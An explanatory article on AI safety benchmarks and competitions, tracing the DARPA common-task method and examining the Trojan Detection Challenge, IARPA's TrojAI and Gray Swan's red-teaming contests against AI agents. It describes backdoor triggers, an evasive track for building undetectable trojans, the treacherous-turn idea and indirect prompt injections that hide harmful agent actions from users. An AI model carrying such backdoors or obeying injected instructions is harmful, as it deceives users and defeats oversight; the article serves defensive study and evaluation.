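# Shared benchmarks and challenges in AI safety research: how they build communities, steer methods and mislead

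## What is a shared benchmark, and where did the practice come from?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems or methods. Some benchmarks are files of questions that anyone can download. Others come with a challenge (also called a competition), a public contest that stays open for a limited time and usually offers prizes. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, now use both. The practice is older than AI safety research and took its modern form in speech recognition and machine translation, where an American defence agency made it part of how it funded research in the 1980s. The benefits and some of the problems of today's safety competitions were already present there.

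### The terms in a small example

Suppose a bank wants software that can tell fraudulent emails from honest ones. Its staff label 5,500 emails by hand. The bank publishes 5,000 of them with their labels and keeps the other 500 private. Three teams build filters from the public emails and submit them by the closing date. The bank then runs every filter on the 500 emails that no team has seen and calculates the share each one labels correctly.

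That share is the metric, the rule that turns an entry's results into a number. The 500 secret emails are the held-out test set, meaning test data whose answers entrants cannot see. The bank also runs a crude filter that it already owns, which searches for suspicious words. This is the baseline, an existing method whose score entrants try to beat. Finally the bank publishes a leaderboard, a public ranking of entries by score:

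| Entry | Score on the public emails | Score on the held-out emails |
|---|---|---|
| Team Birch | 93% | 91% |
| Team Alder | 99% | 86% |
| Baseline | 81% | 80% |
| Team Cedar | 82% | 78% |

Alder's result shows why the bank held some emails back. Its filter had more or less memorised the public emails, so Alder would have won if those were the only test. Cedar scored two percentage points below the baseline, a difference of ten emails out of 500. Chance differences in which emails are held back typically move a score near 80% by almost two points in either direction (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 0.018). Cedar may therefore be no worse than the baseline, but leaderboards rarely report this margin.

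A metric can rely on human judgement instead of automatic scoring. Graham explains in a piece for the OECD that organisers of machine translation contests collect fresh documents from the web so that no team can have seen them, and large numbers of human assessors then judge the translations blind.

### How DARPA came to fund research by testing it

The common task method, which organises research by giving many teams the same data, the same metric and an independent scorer, came out of a funding collapse.

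In 1966 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation. The committee thought the results were poor and recommended spending on basic linguistics instead, and the US government stopped funding machine translation research for well over a decade. Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote of how its researchers raised money, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." His more serious complaint was scientific. He said that researchers would build an elaborate system, that it would do very little or fail for obscure reasons, and that nobody would have learned anything. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, judges that the letter did even more damage than the committee's report.

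The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, backed a project on speech understanding in the early 1970s but cut off the money after three years. About ten years without DARPA funding followed, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022).

IBM continued its work with its own money, and Frederick Jelinek's group there had found an answer to Pierce. They compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a metric that a computer could calculate. Researchers in document search had worked with shared test collections since the 1960s, so the idea was not wholly new. In 1986 Charles Wayne, an official on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, adopted the method for a new speech programme and extended it from a comparison of algorithms to a contest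 between research groups. *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) describes the design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory with no competing system, would apply an objective metric to shared data. This neutral scoring addressed the charge of deceit. Teams would also have to reveal their methods to DARPA and to one another when the results came out, which dealt with Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything.

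In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Nobody can test that, but the preceding decade makes it believable.

The first test took place in March 1987. Pallett (1987) describes it in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. He worked at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which scored the test. The two entrants were Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences from a set of 2,200 that BBN had written. The planners had intended to use 1,200 test recordings for each type of system but settled for 100, partly because processing took so long. The Bureau chose ten speakers with ten sentences each for systems meant to handle any voice, and four speakers with 25 sentences each for systems tuned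 to a particular voice. The teams received the material in the last week of February and reported at the March meeting. The procedure also included live tests in which people read sentences aloud to the systems, which got through three to five sentences in half an hour.

This was much looser than the scheme in Liberman's account. Each team could use its own scoring software if it followed common rules, so the Bureau was not yet a fully independent scorer. Test data had also leaked into the systems. Both teams had all 2,200 sentences, and some of the grammars they used (the rules by which a system discards unlikely strings of words) had been fitted to the complete set, including the test sentences. Pallett recorded all of this. DARPA's programme took several rounds to arrive at the common task method as Liberman describes it.

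Systems that process written language were harder to evaluate. In December 1988 researchers met in Pennsylvania to discuss how to do it. Rome Air Development Center's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989) describes a field with little agreement about test sets, in which even conscientious groups often compared a system only with its own earlier versions. A few months after the meeting, DARPA brought speech and language researchers together, and they disagreed about the metric. Hirshman's *Overview of the DARPA Speech and Natural Language Workshop* (1989) recounts a heated evening session. Speech researchers had always counted correctly transcribed words. Researchers working on spoken-language systems wanted to measure whether a machine had understood the request, which a perfect transcript does not show, and they asked for a task that a person could carry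 out by voice. By the next day most participants seemed to accept something like travel planning.

That became the Air Travel Information System task. Several sites had just finished the task's first common evaluation when DARPA held its third workshop in 1990. Stern adds that the meetings had grown from small informal discussions into a primary forum for major results (*Overview of the Third DARPA Speech and Natural Language Workshop*, 1990). He gives Wayne much of the credit.

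### From a guard against fraud to a community

Wayne's rules had met objections. Pierce's sympathisers held that measuring could not make an impossible project possible, and researchers complained that constant testing felt like being back in primary school. People who run shared tests tend to have Liberman's account of what happened next in mind, whether or not they know its source. His briefest version is in an abstract for a symposium talk, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). He wrote that DARPA's evaluations began as an attempt to guard against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way to get researchers talking to each other about technical matters. He suggested that the most important effects may be lower barriers to entry and faster scientific communication.

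Before the common task, a newcomer to speech recognition had to collect recordings, decide what would count as success and then persuade strangers that the resulting score was meaningful. Afterwards, the newcomer could start from a written task definition, a body of data and a scoring program. Because results from different laboratories were directly comparable, a good idea from one was worth trying in another straight away. Scoring was automatic, so teams could also run it in private. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The slow improvement in scores also gave DARPA something to show its funders in the decades before the research led to a successful product.

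The best single piece of evidence that research groups valued shared evaluations for more than the funding is a count of who took part. *Overview of the 1994 ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop* (Weinstein, 1994) reports that 19 participants entered a recent machine translation evaluation, and that all but three were volunteers without ARPA support. The workshop itself drew 230 people, including 30 from outside the United States, representing nine countries.

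Liberman also compares two conferences from different series. At one in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal metric. At the other, in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods. These figures show that the practice spread, but not that it improved the research. Liberman himself names two rival explanations for the progress of language technology, the rapid growth of digital text and the improvement of machine learning along with the computers to run it. He thinks the change in research culture was probably more important than either, but his evidence does not separate the effects of the three. He is at the Linguistic Data Consortium, a data centre that grew out of the DARPA programmes, and Church, the other main chronicler, has written with him. Both are well informed because they were there, but they also liked the outcome.

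The claim about barriers to entry needs a correction, which comes from Liberman's own side. Publishing a task and a metric had not been enough to open the field, because someone also had to pay for the data and distribute it. Cieri and colleagues recall that in the early 1990s not even the largest companies could easily afford enough language data, and that universities and smaller firms risked being shut out almost entirely. DARPA responded by founding the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. The consortium gives members access to its data for an annual fee.

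The practice then spread well beyond DARPA. In 2008 NIST's *Benchmark Tests* page listed speaker recognition, machine translation and detecting events in video, among others. Academics also set up contests without a government sponsor, including ImageNet, the image-recognition competition associated with the rise of deep learning. Church and Liberman (2021) remark in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the emphasis on shared benchmarks has been good for deep neural networks.

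### The parts of the method

The common task method has five working parts, and a contest can have some of them without the rest.

- Shared data let a reader put a difference in score down to the method and not to the recordings. In the mature DARPA scheme the organisers published training data and a practice test at the start and withheld the final test. The protection wears out with use. Pallett's rules let teams re-run the 1987 test sentences to compare techniques, and he noted that doing this extensively amounts to training on the test.
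- An agreed metric, fixed in advance, keeps entrants from choosing whichever measure flatters them. Much of the work is in dull detail. Under Pallett's rules a sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none, and teams had to divide by the total number of sentences, including any that their system had failed to parse. He even had to rule that Hong Kong was one word and Bering Strait two.
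- A neutral scorer has nothing to gain from the ranking. NIST went on to write the scoring software itself and to publish it at the start of each project, which meant that the teams could check the scorer as well.
- A deadline makes everyone submit work of the same date, so the ranking compares like with like and a funder can set one year's results beside the last. It also limits the number of attempts at the hidden test.
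- A meeting is where a ranking becomes knowledge. Cieri and colleagues stress that teams had to describe their innovations and the effect of each on performance, so that the others could adopt what worked and avoid what had not. They argued about the evaluation criteria too, and changed them for the next round. A leaderboard with no meeting attached loses most of this.

### Why AI safety was slow to get shared tests

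AI safety research covers several different problems. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Misuse occurs when a system works as designed and helps a person do harm. Hidden behaviour appears only in rare circumstances that ordinary testing may never produce. The standard laboratory example is the trojan, behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Deception occurs when a model gives its overseers a false picture of what it is doing or why. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, partly to detect hidden behaviour and deception.

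Robustness aside, these subjects fit the common task method badly, because the method needs an answer key. Speech recognition had one from the start, since a person can listen to a recording and write down the words. For deception, an organiser would need to know what the model had represented as true before marking a statement as a lie, and researchers have no agreed way to determine that. Hidden behaviour is worse, because if a model conceals something well, the organiser does not know about it either and cannot mark an entrant right for finding it. With misuse, whether an answer is dangerous depends on who is asking and what they could have found elsewhere, and careful judges will disagree. The language researchers of 1989 had a similar problem with "understanding" and settled on a concrete task to stand in for it. Safety researchers have had to do much the same. Safety research was also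 a small, young field for a long time, which probably slowed the adoption of shared benchmarks.

### Types of safety challenge

Existing safety challenges fall into three main types, based on what entrants do. Each type has its own substitute for the missing answer key.

In a detection challenge, entrants look for faults that the organisers have planted. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, the organisers train a set of neural networks and put trojans in some of them, and entrants have to identify the affected networks or work out what the triggers are. Because the organisers know every answer, scoring can be as exact as in speech recognition. But the method relies on the assumption that planted faults resemble those that might arise by accident or that a real attacker would leave. A detector could top the leaderboard by learning how the organisers tend to plant faults.

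Other challenges invite entrants to red-team a model, which means trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The organisers write rules for the model, and entrants try to get it to break them. A common metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Because there is no answer key, a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each response broke a rule. The score therefore depends on how the organisers worded the rules and how strict the judge is, so two contests with the same attack success rate may have measured quite different things.

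In the third type, entrants write the benchmarks. A sponsor can offer prizes for new tests where a field has too few, and entrants submit a data set, or a design for one, with an argument that it measures something relevant to safety. The contest is meant to produce shared data and an automatic metric, so the organisers cannot use them to rank the entries. Instead, the opinion of a panel of experts replaces both the metric and the scorer.

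## How does an AI safety challenge work from start to finish?

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 is a good worked example because its organisers published the rules, data and results, along with a note on a mistake in the scoring. Entrants had to find trojans that the organisers had planted in neural networks. The challenge ran from July to early November as an official competition of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois ran it with colleagues there and at other universities, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes.

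### The question and the networks

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge stated their research question on its website: "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" In 2022 the evidence was mixed. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, the report on the contest by Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), notes that recent detectors did very well against existing trojans. But a theoretical paper by Goldwasser and colleagues had just shown that in simple cases an attacker could build trojans that are practically undetectable. Nobody knew which result was the better guide to ordinary neural networks when the attacker tries to conceal the trojan.

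The organisers were interested in more than security, and called trojans the closest modern analogue of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control. The analogy is loose because someone plants a trojan on purpose, whereas a treacherous turn would come from the system's own aims.

The test items took a lot of work to make because each one was an entire neural network that had to be trained, whereas the items in a speech recognition test are recordings. The organisers trained 8,000 networks for the detection and analysis tasks, which came to more than 60 gigabytes of data. All of them classified images: handwritten digits, traffic signs, or small photographs from two standard collections. The trigger was a pattern in the image that made a trojaned network give a fixed answer the organisers had chosen.

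For the main task, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and divided them equally into three sets. Entrants received the first set with labels showing which networks were clean. They received the other two, a validation set for practice and a test set for the final ranking, without labels. To make the trojans harder to find than usual, the organisers created each trojaned network by altering a clean one while keeping it similar to the original, instead of training it from scratch.

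### Five tracks in two rounds

The contest had five tracks, four in a primary round and one in a final round.

- In the detection track, entrants said which networks contained a trojan.
- In target label prediction, every network contained a trojan, and entrants named the wrong answer that it was built to produce.
- In trigger synthesis, entrants marked the place and shape of the trigger within the image.
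- In the evasive trojans track, entrants switched sides and built 200 trojaned networks that the organisers' own detectors would miss.
- In the final round, entrants tried to detect trojans made with a leading method from the evasive track.

In this design, one group of entrants supplied the test for another. The organisers had planned to use the winning evasive entry for the final round, but used the second-placed one, from the NJUST team.

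The obvious drawback of an evasive track is that it rewards people for finding better ways to hide trojans. Mazeika and colleagues justified it by arguing that defenders are better off knowing whether undetectable trojans exist. They also limited it to small networks that read handwritten digits, so nobody could use the entries directly against a modern system.

### Entering

The Trojan Detection Challenge had a prize fund of $50,000. Its *Prizes* page lists first prizes of $10,000 in the detection track, $5,000 in each of the other primary tracks and $3,000 in the final round. It also lists $500 awards for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks and for the best team that had needed financial help to take part. Student teams could apply for $100 of computing time. The organizers invited every first-place team to co-author the paper about the contest and to give a short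 talk at its NeurIPS workshop, which may well matter more to a doctoral student than the money.

A free starter kit gave entrants a working baseline for each track, code for loading the networks, and code for scoring their entries on their own machines. The kit lowered barriers to entry, as Liberman says DARPA's speech tests did.

The organisers also tried to stop well-funded teams from winning simply by using more computing power. A team with enough of it could have trained thousands of extra networks as practice material, so the organisers banned this. They could not monitor the teams' computers, so they relied on honesty and inspected the winners' code.

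The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* limited teams to five submissions a day on the validation set and five in total on the test set. Over the practice phase of about 90 days, a team could have made some 450 validation submissions and slowly fitted its detector to those particular networks. The limit of five test submissions left little room to do the same with the test networks.

Within a week of the practice phase opening, the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge had to replace the validation set because a participant had found a loophole in its networks that gave the answers away. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, they also banned features that were "clearly loopholes". One example was a counter, stored in some networks, that recorded how many batches of data they had processed during training. Teams could still use anything they derived from a network's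 trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Checking and publishing

The primary round closed in late October. Mazeika told entrants in *Primary Round Concluded* (2022) that the organisers had notified the winners but would hold back the test leaderboards until they had verified the submissions. To collect a prize, a team had to hand over its methods, code and models, and the organisers checked by hand whether the code followed the rules. They released the final leaderboards on 27 November, more than three weeks after the contest ended.

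The three-hour workshop took place online on 8 December. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Competition workshop information and free registrations* listed a summary of the results, two invited talks and short talks from the first-place teams about how they had won. The joint paper, whose authors included members of several winning teams, followed in the conference's competition proceedings. The workshop and paper served the same purpose as DARPA's meetings, but under a weaker disclosure rule. Winners had to reveal their methods only to the organisers, who encouraged wider release.

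### Reading the main score

The detection track used a metric called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives every network a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

Suppose a detector gives two trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives five clean networks 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are ten ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. The trojaned network that scored 0.9 outranks all five clean ones, and the one that scored 0.4 outranks three. The detector puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 80%. A detector that guesses at random gets about 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

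AUROC depends only on how a team's scores rank the networks, so the contest can compare teams that use different scales, and nobody has to decide how high a score must be before a network counts as suspicious. But a company checking one downloaded network has to choose that cut-off, and a high AUROC does not determine where it should be.

### What the entrants achieved

Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams signed up and that 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. Nearly two thirds of the teams therefore never entered a result. The later section on field-building discusses whether the members of the 70 teams that did count as new safety researchers.

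| Track | Metric | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label prediction | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Overlap with the true trigger | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | Highest AUROC among three detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The winning detection team, Exness, beat the best baseline by a surprisingly wide margin. The test set held 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The best baseline put roughly 66,000 of these pairs in the wrong order, and Exness about 50. The baselines were well-known detectors from the research literature, so the organisers had not chosen weak ones.

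Finding the trigger itself was much harder. The overlap score divides the area shared by the guess and the true trigger by the total area the two cover. If both are the same size, a score of 28.4% means they share about 44% of their area. So the winning team's guesses usually covered part of the trigger but didn't match its outline. Some of the shortfall might not be the entrants' fault, because planting one trigger can accidentally create other working triggers. The organisers had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which should have limited the problem.

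In the final round, the published detectors did worse against NJUST's trojans than against the organisers' own, yet two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still catch a trojan that escapes every existing one. This is the contest's most useful finding, and it would have been hard to get without the two-round design. A researcher who tests a new trojan only against published detectors learns little about how well hidden it is.

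### Why simple statistics won

For most of the image collections, the winner, Exness, calculated simple summary statistics from the parameters in each layer of a network and trained a basic statistical model on them to tell trojaned networks from clean ones, instead of searching for triggers. IUB, one of the two teams with a perfect score in the final round, also worked directly on the parameters but used a more complicated classifier. The organisers had not expected this to work so well, because a network has vastly more parameters than an image has pixels, and a trojan might have altered them too subtly to show up in summary statistics.

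The organisers take this to mean that trojans are hard to plant without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which would be good news for defenders. But the detectors may instead have picked up a trace of how this particular dataset was made. The trojaned networks were trained by a different procedure from the clean ones, and any difference in procedure can show up in the parameters, whether or not it has anything to do with trojans. The July loophole shows that the first version of the data did contain giveaways. The new rule removed those in a network's bookkeeping, but it could not remove a similar trace from the parameters, which it expressly allowed teams to use.

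The final round somewhat supports the organisers, because analysing parameters still worked on trojans made with a method NJUST had devised itself. But all the networks in that round classified handwritten digits, and all the trojans came from that one method.

The best outside evidence comes from TrojAI, a longer US government programme on the same problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe how one of its methods performed on the challenge's published networks. The method looks for a simple dividing line between the parameters of clean and trojaned networks. It first sorts the parameters, because a network's internal units can come in any order without changing what the network does. Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% on the digit networks and from 44% to 90% on the traffic-sign networks. These results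 show that the signal is real and that a second simple method can find it, but reusing the same data cannot show where the signal came from.

Other findings by Reese and colleagues support the less flattering reading. They say that trojans are significantly easier to find in parameters when the networks are altered copies of one original than when each was trained from scratch. The challenge's networks apparently did not share a single original, so the comparison is imperfect. They also found many detectors extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The same sorting method scored above 90% in several TrojAI rounds but did barely better than guessing in another, where a rival method reached 93%.

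Both readings are probably partly right. An experiment could separate them without much work. It would give the clean networks an equal amount of harmless extra training, then test the detectors on trojans made by methods absent from their training examples. Until someone does that, the 99.98% shows only how well a detector can do with a thousand labelled examples from the same source as the test, which a company that downloads one suspect network from the internet doesn't have.

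### A fault in the metric

The evasive track had a scoring error, which the organisers admit in their report. Entrants had to make trojans that three detectors would miss, and a lower AUROC counted as better. The target should have been 50%, the score for random guessing, but teams still ranked higher for going below it.

The earlier example shows why this is wrong. Suppose the five clean networks still score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but an entrant reworks the two trojaned networks until the detector gives them 0.4 and 0.15. The first trojaned network outranks three clean ones and the second outranks one, so the detector gets four of the ten pairs right, an AUROC of 40%. That beats 50% on the leaderboard. But a defender can reverse the detector and treat low scores as suspicious, which corrects the other six pairs and gives an AUROC of 60%. The trojans are then easier to find than if the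 entrant had stopped at 50%. If the entrant had reached 0%, reversing the detector would have made it perfect.

Two of the three detectors were vulnerable to this because they followed fixed rules. The third, MNTD, was trained separately on each team's submitted networks, so it could learn which direction was suspicious. The official score was the highest of the three AUROCs, which hid part of the problem. If the highest AUROC was 50% and another was 10%, the official score was 50%, even though reversing the second detector's scores would raise its AUROC to 90%. Subtracting any AUROC below 50% from 100% before taking the highest would have fixed this.

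The damage seems to have been limited. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning trojans outperformed their own trojans even after allowing for reversal, and that the winners reduced MNTD to chance. Still, specialists wrote a metric that looked sensible but rewarded the wrong thing, and the flaw became clear only through a contest. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

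### The 2023 edition

The organisers ran the challenge again at NeurIPS 2023, this time on language models, with separate tracks for red teaming. For the trojan tracks, they planted 1,000 text triggers in a model from the openly available Pythia family. The triggers led to 100 different harmful outputs, ten triggers for each. Entrants saw all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

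*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ranking used the average of two scores. The first measured whether the text a team submitted made the model produce the harmful output. The second, called recall, measured how closely that text resembled the triggers the organisers had planted.

Teams did extremely well at making the outputs appear but failed to recover the intended triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), by members of a team that won one of the trojan tracks, reports scores of 97% and 98% on the first task. On the second, no team's recall exceeded 17%, and random text would have scored about 14 to 16% because the metric gives partial credit for words that happen to match. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later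 retrospective by one entrant, lists three standard methods with recall between 10.5% and 13.1%, below the 14% it reports for randomly chosen sentences.

The teams had found other text that happened to produce the same outputs. Anyone who knows the output in advance can apparently find such text without learning what the attacker planted. The first part of the score is therefore rather weak evidence about trojans, yet it dominated the average. A team with 98% on the first part and 17% on the second averages 57.5%. It would still have averaged 56% with 14% recall, which a lucky guesser could get.

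A real defender would have less information than these entrants. Straznickas and colleagues point out that teams had the exact list of harmful outputs, some of the true triggers, and a copy of the model from before the tampering. They also think that detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the trigger, but the 2023 contest did not include a detection task.

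### The longer-running government programme

TrojAI began before the challenge and outlasted both editions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 and started work in 2020. NIST, the laboratory that had scored DARPA's speech tests, ran the evaluations. During the programme, the test teams built 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans. The teams started with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, cybersecurity tools and finally language models.

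TrojAI differed most from the NeurIPS contest in who held the test networks. Entrants to the NeurIPS contest downloaded them and sent back predictions, whereas TrojAI's teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden networks using machines cut off from the internet. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST kept the networks hidden because a team that has them can study them by hand, which defeats the purpose of building an automatic detector, and may notice clues that no automatic tool would have. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours and gradually tune a detector to the test set by watching their scores, so NIST kept a third set of networks in reserve to see how much of that had happened.

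TrojAI had trouble with its metric too. It first used cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the detector was. If a detector gives a clean network a 90% chance of containing a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 99.9% the penalty is about 6.9, although a user would draw the same wrong conclusion from either. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores without improving detection. The programme eventually made AUROC its main metric. Over time it also gave teams fewer example networks, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned, to better match a real defender's position.

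The detectors remained unreliable despite more years and more money. In one language-model round, four teams' detectors reached a perfect AUROC on a test set of just 12 models. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. False alarms also persisted, because clean networks can develop weaknesses on their own that look like trojans. Reese and colleagues also say they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did.

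The two efforts shared people. Di Tang, who won the evasive track and tied for first in the final round, appears in the TrojAI report among the researchers from Indiana University Bloomington. A short public contest may be better at attracting many participants, while a funded programme can pay for hidden test machines and years of follow-up, but both drew on a small pool of specialists.

### Where the work stood in 2025 and 2026

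Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) took up the problem that no one had solved in 2023. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, they added a verification stage meant to distinguish a planted trigger from other text that has the same effect. They tested it partly on TrojAI's models and call the results promising, though these fall short of a solution.

TrojAI has ended. Its final report, dated January 2026, treats trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem. It says that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete, and that nobody can yet be certain they have removed a trojan. The programme did not test reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues write that it "feels" as if TrojAI is ending too soon, and that other DARPA and IARPA programmes are looking to continue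 the work.

Papers on detecting trojans, also called backdoors, have kept appearing, including *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), but the 2023 result has not been overturned on its own terms. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, the entrant's October 2026 account, still reports 16.7% as its best recall. It suggests that the gap between producing an output and finding the planted trigger grows as models get larger, and leaves that for others to test.

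## What do public red-teaming competitions produce, and who decides what counts?

Public red-teaming competitions rely on a judge instead of an answer key. They have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks, which developers and governments want for testing and strengthening models. They have also produced model rankings that are harder to interpret than they look. In the largest contests, the companies whose models are being tested help pay for the prizes and help decide what counts as a failure.

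### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the Arena, a website where the AI security company Gray Swan hosts red-teaming contests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it alongside developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, such as by sending an email or changing a database. The challenge covered 22 models, some of them unreleased, in 44 invented settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that held the records of 100 patients and was never allowed to show one patient's file to another. In another, it scored job applications. All the tools were simulated, so no real records or money were at risk.

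*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, sorts the participants' goals into four groups: getting an agent to leak confidential information, adopt an aim that overrides its safety rules, produce prohibited content, or take a prohibited action. New scenarios appeared each week. Participants did not know which company's model they were attacking. The $171,800 prize fund rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a target.

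Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, an average of some 900 each, and more than 62,000 succeeded. There were too many entries for a human to judge. Depending on the scenario, the judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken a particular action, a panel of three language models that read the conversation and voted, or both. Participants whose entries failed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day. If the appeal failed too, they could ask for a person at the UK AI Security Institute to review the entry.

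Appeals could correct only wrongful rejections, because participants had no reason to report a success that the judge should have refused. Zou and colleagues checked some entries by hand and found several such successes. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and an entry passed in which the agent repeated the word "week-end" 100 times. Another task required an agent to overcharge for insulin knowingly, but an entry passed in which the agent had been fooled into thinking the price was legal. The count of 62,000 successes is therefore probably somewhat too high, but the organisers give no error rate, so the size of the excess is unknown.

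### How the entries became a benchmark

The organisers then built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the successful entries. They filtered the entries with a stricter judge, a language model instructed to give a low score when in doubt, and kept up to five of the remaining attacks for each pairing of a model with a scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were 968 pairings and room for 4,840 attacks. The benchmark contains 4,700, so participants had found five convincing attacks for nearly every pairing.

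Zou and colleagues ran these attacks against 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% after ten. The attacks also worked on two of the 19 that had not been in the contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody had tailored an attack to either one, so the weaknesses must be common to many models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

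Every attack in the benchmark had already succeeded at least once, so these percentages measure how a model performs against a selection of the best attacks from 2,000 people. A company can't learn from them how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

The organisers decided to keep the benchmark on a private leaderboard and to refresh it with attacks from later contests. They wanted to prevent misuse of the attacks and to stop developers from tuning their models to them (see the section on scores as targets).

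### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate depends heavily on the denominator the organisers choose. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions and got 12.7% overall. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. Both figures are valid, but comparing one contest's per-session rate with another's per-attempt rate is misleading.

The report's claim of a 100% violation rate means that every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. People made about 1,860 attempts, on average, on each pairing of a model with a scenario. If an agent failed only once in 400 attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would still have a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,860. The 100% rate therefore partly reflects the number of attempts. It still matters to a company whose agent handles payments, because a thief may need to succeed only once.

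Participants also choose which scenarios to attack, which can distort a comparison between models. Suppose attackers break either of two agents in 2% of attempts in a hard scenario and 20% of attempts in an easy one. Participants make 1,000 attempts on the first agent, 900 in the hard scenario, perhaps because a prize for the first success is still open there, and 100 in the easy one. They also make 1,000 attempts on the second agent, but split them evenly. The first agent fails 18 + 20 = 38 times, a rate of 3.8%, and the second fails 10 + 100 = 110 times, a rate of 11%. The second looks almost three times as weak, although the two agents are equally strong.

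When a model enters has a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Red Teaming Challenge late, after participants had spent weeks learning what worked on other models. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

The same caution applies to the contest's most practical finding, that indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. Participants could write to the agent directly or use an indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For prohibited actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The two routes came with different scenarios, so some of the gap may exist because the indirect scenarios were easier. But the gap is large, and it appeared in all three groups of goals where participants could try both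 routes.

Gray Swan's next big contest focused on indirect attacks and controlled some of these distortions better. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran for three weeks in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Each participant saw the models under random code names and started with one selected at random. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers.

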